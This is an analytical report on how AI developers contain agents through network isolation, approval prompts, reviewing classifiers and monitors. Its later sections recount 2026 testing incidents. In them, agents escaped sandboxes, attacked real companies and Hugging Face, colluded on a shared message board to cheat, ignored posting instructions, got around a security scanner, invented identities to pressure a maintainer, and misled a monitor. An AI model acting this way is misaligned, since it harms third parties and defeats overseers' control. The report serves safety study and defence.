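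Another option is to separate reading from acting. When Anthropic's Claude Code fetches a web page, a separate model call usually reads it and passes an answer to the main agent, which does not see the raw page. Instructions hidden in the page can then affect the main agent only if they carry over into that answer. This probably stops some attacks, though the hidden instructions could also manipulate the first model.

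Logged-out sessions limit what an agent can do on the sites it visits. If the browser is not signed in to the user's accounts, a malicious page cannot make the agent read the user's email or order something with a saved card. The agent also cannot do many of the tasks people want help with, because they require an account.

Permissions can also allow some actions on a site and block others. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a research system that checks a browser agent's web requests instead of its clicks, because an agent cannot change anything on a website without sending it a request. In principle, a rule could let an agent view a shopping basket but refuse the request that places the order. Commercial products also block some sites and ask the user to confirm certain actions.

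All of these measures leave the connection open. A live browser has to send requests to the sites it visits, and some of those sites may be hostile. A browsing agent therefore depends more than an offline coding agent on the model detecting attacks and the user noticing mistakes.

### Why the closed default lasted for coding

The closed default protects customers' own code and passwords, so they have a direct reason to want it. A limit that mainly protected strangers would probably have been less popular with them.

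The setup phase also makes the block much less limiting. An agent that could never download a package would fail at a large share of programming tasks. With the packages already installed, the agent can edit code and run tests offline, and the block hinders it only when it discovers halfway through that it needs something else.

The limit probably lasted partly because users could lift it. Those who complained in June 2025 could allow internet access in their own environments, so they did not have to persuade OpenAI to open the network for everyone or find another product.

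But these reasons apply almost equally to Claude Code and Copilot, whose makers chose an allowlist instead, so they explain more about why some limit lasted than why OpenAI's default is stricter. Customers who follow the companies' advice may also move in different directions. Anthropic suggests that cautious organisations start its chat apps with the network off, then allow package sources, then add domains as needed. OpenAI's September 2026 documentation suggests that people who turn on access start with a preset list and narrow it.

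### Whether a default that users can switch off is a restriction

Such a default is a real restriction against prompt injection as long as the user leaves it on, but it hardly restrains the user. Codex's cloud setting is part of the environment's configuration, so text in a bug report should not be able to change it. But a user who wants to give an agent unrestricted internet access can simply change the setting, so the default does little about the broader worry that people will keep giving AI systems more affordances.

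Its practical value therefore depends on how many people change it, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure. The closest data is about Claude Code on users' own computers. UpGuard (2026), which sells security products, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub, each listing the permissions a user had granted for a project. Many let Claude download content from the web without asking. In a later press release, UpGuard reported that one in five developers had let coding agents take high-risk actions without human oversight.

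These figures probably don't apply to Codex. People who publish their settings may be unusually careless or unusually experienced, and a user who never changed a permission might have no settings file to publish. Approving downloads on a laptop is also different from opening the network in a cloud container that holds only one project. Still, the figures give reason to doubt that almost everyone leaves a protective default unchanged.

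Organisations can control internet access instead of leaving the decision to individual users, though this is easier in some products than in others. Anthropic lets the owner of a company account create a shared cloud environment with a fixed allowlist, but offers no way to impose one allowlist on every member's personal environments. OpenAI is stricter with the Codex agents its own staff use. Its network policy permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web search must use stored pages, and employees cannot override the requirements that administrators set.

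## Human approval and blocked actions

An agent that can use websites can also spend money, send messages and delete files there. Companies therefore limit what an agent can do as well as what it can connect to. Some limits require the agent to ask a person before acting, and others block a website or task altogether. Examples from 2025 include OpenAI's Operator (January), its successor ChatGPT agent (July), and Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome (August), now called Claude in Chrome.

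### From the request to the final click

If a user asks one of these agents to buy a birthday present, the model first has to accept the task, which it usually will. OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to hire a job applicant. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) adds gambling and purchases of regulated goods to the list.

The agent then has to open a shop's website. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent from some sites associated with harmful or illegal activity. Anthropic's pilot blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and let users grant or revoke access to other sites one by one. In the current extension's manual mode, Claude first writes a plan that names the sites it will visit, then waits for the user to approve the plan or ask for changes.

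If a shop required an account, Operator asked the user to take over the browser and type the password, and took no screenshots while they did. OpenAI also required users to supervise the agent on sensitive sites, such as email or banking. In ChatGPT agent, this "watch mode" stayed on for the rest of the task and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch mode ensured that the user was present, but not that they were paying attention.

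Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes OpenAI's instructions to the agent to ask the user before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as placing an order, but not before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart. This seems like the right place to ask, because the user can check the whole order at once and still cancel without consequences. Claude for Chrome similarly asked before it published something, made a purchase or shared personal data.

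OpenAI could enforce its site blocks in software, but it relied on the model to recognise which actions were important enough to need confirmation. OpenAI measured this as "confirmation recall", the share of relevant actions for which the agent asked the user first. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% in May for a new version of Operator, up from 92%. ChatGPT agent scored 91% in July, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It did better on the most serious actions, scoring 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI did not report how many cases these figures were based on.

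Refusals were less reliable. ChatGPT agent declined 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the version of Operator it replaced. A transfer that the model wrongly accepted should still have triggered a request for confirmation, which is a good reason to use both safeguards.

### What remained by late 2026

OpenAI has since retired both of its agents, and its *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* reports that weekly users fell from four million to under one million within months, partly because people did not know what the agent was for, so safety does not seem to have been the main reason for the retirement. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the replacement, a browser that ChatGPT Work operates on a remote computer.

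| Point in the task | Control in 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the task | OpenAI's agents declined account transfers and some other tasks | OpenAI may restrict actions in the cloud browser but does not list them in its guide; Anthropic prohibits investment trades, among other actions |
| Opening a site | Anthropic blocked financial, adult and piracy sites | Anthropic still blocks adult and piracy sites, but Claude can open financial sites with permission |
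| Signing in | The user took over OpenAI's browser | The user fills in a secure form, and the model cannot see the username or password |
| Working on a sensitive site | OpenAI's agents required supervision | OpenAI's cloud browser can keep working after the user leaves |
| Taking the final step | The agents asked before a purchase or message | ChatGPT still asks; Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits purchases |

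Requirements to ask the user for confirmation lasted best. The cloud browser asks before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does anything else that would be hard to reverse, and permission to use a website does not count as permission to pay there. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists similar actions that need confirmation in ChatGPT's desktop browser, including purchases, messages, deletions and changes to account permissions. ChatGPT asks again before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task.

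MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* confirms that, by default, the cloud browser also needs the user's approval before it visits a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT judge whether an address looks safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

The new way of signing in probably protects passwords at least as well as the old one. A second model checks the page for signs of phishing before the user types anything, and the password goes directly to the remote browser, so the agent never receives it. But the user stays signed in until the session expires, so the agent still has access to the account in future tasks.

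Supervised use is the control that disappeared. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might revisit watch mode. Its Atlas browser, which it planned to shut down in August 2026, also paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching. The cloud browser, by contrast, can work with the user's computer closed and stops only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. For the Codex desktop app, OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises people to stay present while the agent changes payment or password settings, so supervision there is mostly a recommendation. A "locked use" option also lets Codex operate apps after a Mac locks.

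Watch mode was a poor fit for a product that people buy to free up their time for other things. It is hard to know how much protection users lost along with it, because OpenAI's 2025 system card reports test results for confirmations but not for watch mode.

Anthropic used to block Claude in Chrome from financial sites, but Claude now asks before opening them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Anthropic has apparently tightened the limit on purchases. Claude asked before buying something in the pilot, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take regardless of the user's settings, along with creating accounts and permanently deleting files.

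It is unclear how firm this ban is, because according to the safety page, users are responsible for purchases Claude makes for them. One of the two pages allows Claude to enter sensitive data with explicit permission, while the other prohibits it entirely.

Companies that buy these products can set firmer limits. Administrators can block websites and desktop applications, and an employee's approval cannot override the block, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. OpenAI also sets a few limits for all users. For example, Codex cannot operate terminal apps or its own app through the screen, since that might let it avoid its other restrictions.

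### How people use approval prompts

A confirmation prompt protects users only if they read it. The best public data on this comes from Claude Code, which prompts users to approve shell commands and file changes far more often than a browsing agent prompts them to approve purchases.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience, and jc-aiwiki summarises its main figures. The other figures below come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

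| Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | Claude Code users, reported in August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | Claude Code users, reported in August 2026 | 39% |
| Use of full automatic approval | People who signed up after 19 September 2025 | About 20% among those with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Rate at which users interrupted Claude | Claude Code users, by experience | 5% at about 10 sessions, around 9% among experienced users |
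| Sessions that began with permission checks off | Interactive Claude Code sessions | 25% |
| People who had ever turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | Claude Code users | 62% |

The 97% figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's earlier 93%, so the comparison with plans is more informative. Users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, so they do read some of what Claude shows them. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejections don't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

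Automatic approval and interruptions both rose with users' experience. Experienced users apparently check fewer actions in advance and step in more often during the work. This can be a reasonable way to supervise a long task, but a user can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

The figures also don't prove that experience makes people more trusting. Someone who reaches 750 sessions within months of signing up is an unusually heavy user and may have preferred fewer approval prompts from the start. Anthropic adds that users at the time had to approve each action by hand by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit their preferences.

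In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had also written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules seem to have been very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or contact a server just as a shell command can. For these users, the requirement to ask first was already much weaker than under the default settings.

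### From a person to a reviewing model

Anthropic responded by having a classifier review actions in place of the user. It made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first, and people who had set another default kept it. In October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. The browser extension's side panel now also approves actions automatically by default when it runs as a Cowork session. Claude Code therefore no longer asks first by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although users can switch this back on.

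Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier decides. Claude can read files and edit the project without a review, since neither usually does lasting damage. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer generally go to the classifier. A quick first stage either allows the action or flags it, and leans towards flagging. Flagged actions go to a slower second stage, which reasons about them before making the final decision.

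The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removes these because the agent's arguments or an attacker's text could lead the classifier to approve something it should block. But without them, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

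When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

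OpenAI has moved more cautiously. *Auto-review* describes a second agent that can answer approval requests for the user, but in September 2026 OpenAI still sent them to a person by default. The reviewer mainly handles requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, whereas Anthropic's classifier checks shell commands whether or not a sandbox is on. OpenAI's reviewer can also read the agent's visible messages and the results of its tools, which gives it more context but more text that might mislead it. Requests to operate a new desktop app still go to the user.

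OpenAI has the reviewer refuse critical-risk actions and approve high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough. The agent has to stop after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

The best argument for these reviewers is that people often miss dangerous commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have stopped only six more commands.

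The testers probably took less care than they would have with their own files. They knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and had no real project to lose. The gap is so large that I would be surprised if this explained all of it, but the 13.6% figure shouldn't be read as the rate for working developers.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

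The main argument against the change is that it replaces a fixed stop with a judgement. Requiring a click before every command may annoy people, but it applies every time, whereas a classifier can let a command run without anyone seeing it. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history.

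Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse for people who read every request carefully, and still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves. Auto mode is almost certainly an improvement for the many people who had turned the checks off. Whether the new default was a good idea depends heavily on which group is larger, and the figures on settings suggest that careful readers are a minority.

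Prompt injection tests show a less clear benefit. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack agents, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the permission checks off, so the classifier could make little difference. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, but full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole drop.

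### Evidence about consequential actions

OpenAI has kept the requirement, from Operator through to the cloud browser, that its agents ask for confirmation before purchases, messages and other actions with lasting effects. It has good evidence from 2025 that they asked when they should have, and the GPT-5.6 system card still included confirmations. Anthropic's ban on purchases is stricter as written, but Anthropic has not published a comparable test of it.

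OpenAI measured whether the agent asked, not whether the user noticed a wrong price or a message to the wrong person. Purchase confirmations are rarer than shell prompts and much easier to understand, so people probably do better with them than Anthropic's testers did. This would be fairly easy to test by changing the price or address in a mock order and counting how many people still approve it.

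## Isolation during testing and training, and how it failed in 2026

Customers' agents run behind several protections, including classifiers, approval prompts and limits on files and connections. To measure how well a new model can hack, a company switches many of these off, because it would learn little about the ability of a model that refuses to hack. Isolation then has to prevent most of the harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, all disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real people or companies.

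Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the companies' models as having "escaped internal testing environments". That description fits OpenAI's agents, which broke through a closed network, but most of the other agents already had internet access. An outside company that tested models for Anthropic, Google and Meta had left it on by mistake, and AISI had provided it deliberately.

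### OpenAI's closed network

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to write a working attack on software with a known flaw. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection. Their only outside access was to install software packages, which an internal service fetched from public registries.

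That service was the weak point, because it needed its own route to the internet and large numbers of agents shared it. In its later technical report, OpenAI found that agents had reached the internet through the service in May, during training, and had taken control of it in late June. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The rebuilt version blocked the first few attempts to reach outside addresses, but by 8 July agents were online again through a different flaw, which the service's developer had not known about.

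Over the next five days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them pass the test. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them made contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

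Agents also got past other barriers. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package service instead. Blocking direct connections could not help much while an approved service offered another route. On 19 July, agents escaped a container through a kernel flaw and moved into OpenAI's wider research systems.

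OpenAI mentions existing security exercises but describes no deliberate attempt to break this isolation before the agents did so. The repairs in early July closed the routes that agents had already used but did not remove the connection itself.

One outside barrier, the isolation around customers' containers at the cloud computing company Modal, apparently held. The agents took over an application that a Modal customer had left open to anyone on the internet, and used it as a base. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the attack did not compromise Modal's own platform, and OpenAI reported the same. Neither company describes the agents trying to get from the customer's container into the rest of Modal, so this is only modest evidence that Modal's isolation is strong.

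### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July it announced three incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

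Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it during the roughly one hour it was available. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

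The models found an open connection, so they had no barrier to defeat, and they used fairly basic techniques. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended, which is probably right for these runs.

The open connection does not explain why the agents carried on after reaching real companies. Anthropic found that the models had tended to interpret evidence of the real internet as part of a simulation, and it withdrew its initial description of the incidents as more of an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. Mythos 5 usually kept attacking even when researchers edited its records to make it more obvious that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that it was allowed to attack.

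Google and Meta had similar incidents at Irregular. In September, Google confirmed that its model Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular had not meant to give the model internet access, and the fictional target again had the same name as a real company. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real.

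Meta's case is less well documented. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Irregular inadvertently gave one of Meta's models internet access. In a statement carried by Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta confirmed that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. It promised a full account after its investigation.

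The three companies' cases are not independent evidence about isolation. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues were behind Gemini's case and those of other developers' models, and that it had since fixed them. A person familiar with the matter also told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side may have expected the other to handle part of the isolation.

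### Open access at AISI

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' classifiers to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on simulated computer networks that AISI wanted to compare. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it considered several cases close calls because people's vigilance had stopped the agents and no technical barrier would have.

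The agents ran inside virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. This doesn't show that the virtual machines were secure, because an agent with open internet access has much less reason to attack its sandbox than one confined to it.

### The pause and return of OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another containment problem, this one outside the company's hacking tests. OpenAI had released a general-purpose model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, to a limited group of its staff. One of the model's tasks was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions,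 and took about an hour to find a flaw in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access.

The upload did little damage. OpenAI closed it quickly, though other participants had already seen the idea and built on it. In a more worrying case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately got around a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

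OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

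That label may be a little generous, since in one of the misses the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' computing resources. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and by 20 July it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in several weeks. That same day, its investigators were linking the attack on Hugging Face to other agents, from tests in which OpenAI had intentionally left the new safeguards off.

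| Case | State of the barrier | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Closed, apart from a shared package service | Broke out through the service, and did so again after repairs |
| OpenAI, long-running model | Closed | Found a flaw in the sandbox and uploaded results to GitHub |
| Anthropic, Google and Meta, at Irregular | Open by mistake | Used the connection to reach real companies |
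| AISI | Open on purpose | Acted against outsiders but did not attack the sandbox |

### What the rates measure

Readers cannot use the published counts to calculate a rate of misbehaviour for each model or tester, because the organisations counted different things.

| Search | What it found | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 runs | 122 runs, all with open internet access |
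| Anthropic, July | 3 incidents, in 6 runs | 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access |
| Anthropic, later | 4 incidents, in 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to hacking |
| METR, on OpenAI | About 700 agents in the attack | Tens of thousands of agents on a closed network |

AISI's figure works out to about 8% of runs, and the figure from Anthropic's first search to about one run in 23,500. AISI counted failed attempts, such as the rejected code, while Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access to real systems. All of AISI's agents had a working connection and a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that no legitimate solution existed. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered a much wider range of tests.

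The overall rate also depends on which models were tested. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of AISI's 122 runs but 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of Mythos 5's runs went out of bounds, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for Sol. Even these figures are uncertain. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

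Anthropic's first scan for incidents used an AI agent to find the relevant records, but it missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set, so "four in 141,006" would combine a count from one search with a total from another. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the remaining 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This makes many undiscovered cases less likely, but dividing four by 481 million would mostly reflect how many transcripts Anthropic searched.

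These figures don't measure what happens when ordinary customers use the models. The testers had asked the agents to hack something, deliberately chosen difficult tasks, and removed classifiers that would normally block such work. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. But customers' agents often have a live internet connection, so their better record is due more to training and classifiers than to isolation.

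### Impossible tasks, persistence and late detection

Many of the OpenAI agents that went out of bounds had a task they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways to cheat. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard, though ExploitGym's creators had suspected that a fraction of the tasks were impossible.

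OpenAI had seen the same pattern in training. In May, an agent needed files from the internet, which it could not reach, so it tried to get out through the package service. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. AISI also thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but it does not think this fully explains the misbehaviour, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to succeed.

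Persistence made the problem worse. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason about a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. It had trained the long-running research model not to give up. Anthropic's incidents also came from long runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Training may have rewarded the wrong kind of persistence. Both companies use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often, sometimes because doing so had helped it complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved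 more than Anthropic's public models did. This supports the idea that faulty training tasks can produce such behaviour, though Anthropic doubts that they were the only cause of its own incidents. It had seen milder recklessness before, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials.

Shared services let the agents help one another. OpenAI's agents should not have been able to communicate, but one that discovered a flaw or a password could pass it to hundreds of others. At AISI, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Separating agents from the internet therefore isn't enough if they can still leave notes for one another in a shared place. Anthropic's incidents happened without such cooperation.

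The organisations also noticed late. OpenAI had several chances to act earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet without permission | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected unusual network activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
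| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and had announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. In early July, the leaders in charge of incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

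Anthropic took even longer, discovering its January incident in August. None of the organisations in its first three cases had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them. AISI was faster, discovering the problem three days after the activity started and containing its agents within about an hour. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised the developers had not been watching such tests in real time.

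### What changed under production safeguards

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the harness and system prompt from its products. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's request. OpenAI reports that attempts to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the product setup.

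This is a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the model, and it suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set them up. But the experiments were preliminary, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. The figure is also relative. If 5% of runs had led to an attack, a 100-fold drop would leave five in 10,000, which would still be a concern for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time.

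Other production safeguards would probably have helped too. OpenAI found that Codex's reviewing agent, Auto-review, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers in its later model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. The companies ran these checks on incidents they already understood, so the results are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle different attacks.

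Testers can't leave all of these safeguards on, because the test is meant to show what a model could do for someone who had removed them. A classifier that blocks the first step would hide that. But the production results suggest a partial remedy, which is to keep limits on where an agent may act while removing the limits on what it may attempt inside the exercise.

### Repairs to laboratory isolation

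Anthropic now recommends that hacking tests run without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model itself, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox. AISI still wants realistic tests, but it will require a positive reason for internet access and will restrict where agents can connect. It says it already had such controls in all its other evaluations. AISI considers its earlier decision to leave the internet open a reasonable trade-off for weaker models, but it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

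OpenAI first blocked the package service and then removed it from the research environment. High-risk agents must now run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. The two sets are independent, so an agent that breaks through one should still be contained by the other. The agents may not reach the live internet, even indirectly, and can use a service that supplies stored pages only when a particular job needs it.

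Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It has moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation, and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the sandbox before each evaluation. As part of the check, the organisation asks the model to look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also asks organisations to confirm that the task is solvable, which would remove one of the pressures behind the OpenAI attack.

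The wording of the instructions has also changed. In the Irregular tests, the prompt included the false statement that Claude had no internet access. Once the model found a connection, that statement gave it a reason to treat real companies as part of a simulation. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone misconfigures the network. Prompts should also name the permitted targets.

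There is some evidence that written boundaries help. When researchers added clues that Opus 4.7 lacked authorisation, it went ahead with its attack much less often. But OpenAI's long-running model had a clear instruction to post only to Slack and went to GitHub anyway, so a written boundary is best treated as a supplement to a closed network.

The last major repair is live monitoring. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

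OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so an earlier alert might not have stopped the attack. OpenAI has therefore changed its rule for responding to alerts as well as its software. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule seems at least as important as the monitor, because the decision no longer depends on how serious one on-call employee thinks the activity is.

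A model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested one such monitor on the Mythos 5 incident and found that it would have missed the attack, because the model's statements led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem by ignoring the agent's explanations. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in all of these incidents, but it is still working on the monitors that review records afterwards.

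These measures delayed research and testing. OpenAI accepted slower research while it tightened its systems, and paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and has since resumed them under the new rules. Developers need these tests to decide which safeguards a model requires, so they have a practical reason to keep the repairs as long as testing remains possible.

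### Whether isolation failed or was missing

Some people concluded from the summer's events that isolation does not work against capable models. A specialist in Linux containers wrote in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* that "containers don't contain", because of kernel flaws. The ExploitGym incident supports this view more than any other, because OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, combined them to escape, and got out again within two days of a repair.

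OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports the same conclusion. Earlier models had also failed to upload their results on the same task, but OpenAI said they "would simply stop and return to the user" when they met a barrier. The sandbox had looked effective because no model had tried hard enough to find the flaw. Other restrictions may look effective for the same reason.

The other explanation is that most of these agents met no working barrier, or only one, and it fits most of the cases. Irregular's error accounts for the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, and AISI had chosen to leave the internet open, so none of these cases shows that a closed network would have failed. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests inside its own sandboxes, it found that models had exploited several configuration errors but had never reached outside systems that were off limits. This is encouraging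 but not conclusive, because Anthropic was reviewing its own work with automated tools and its earlier search had missed an incident.

Even in the OpenAI case, missing layers of protection were part of the problem. Many agents shared one service with a route to the internet, and at first they also shared a password for it. When an agent tried to connect directly, the network controls stopped it. Better separation would have made the attack harder, and an earlier response to the alerts might have ended it before it reached Hugging Face.

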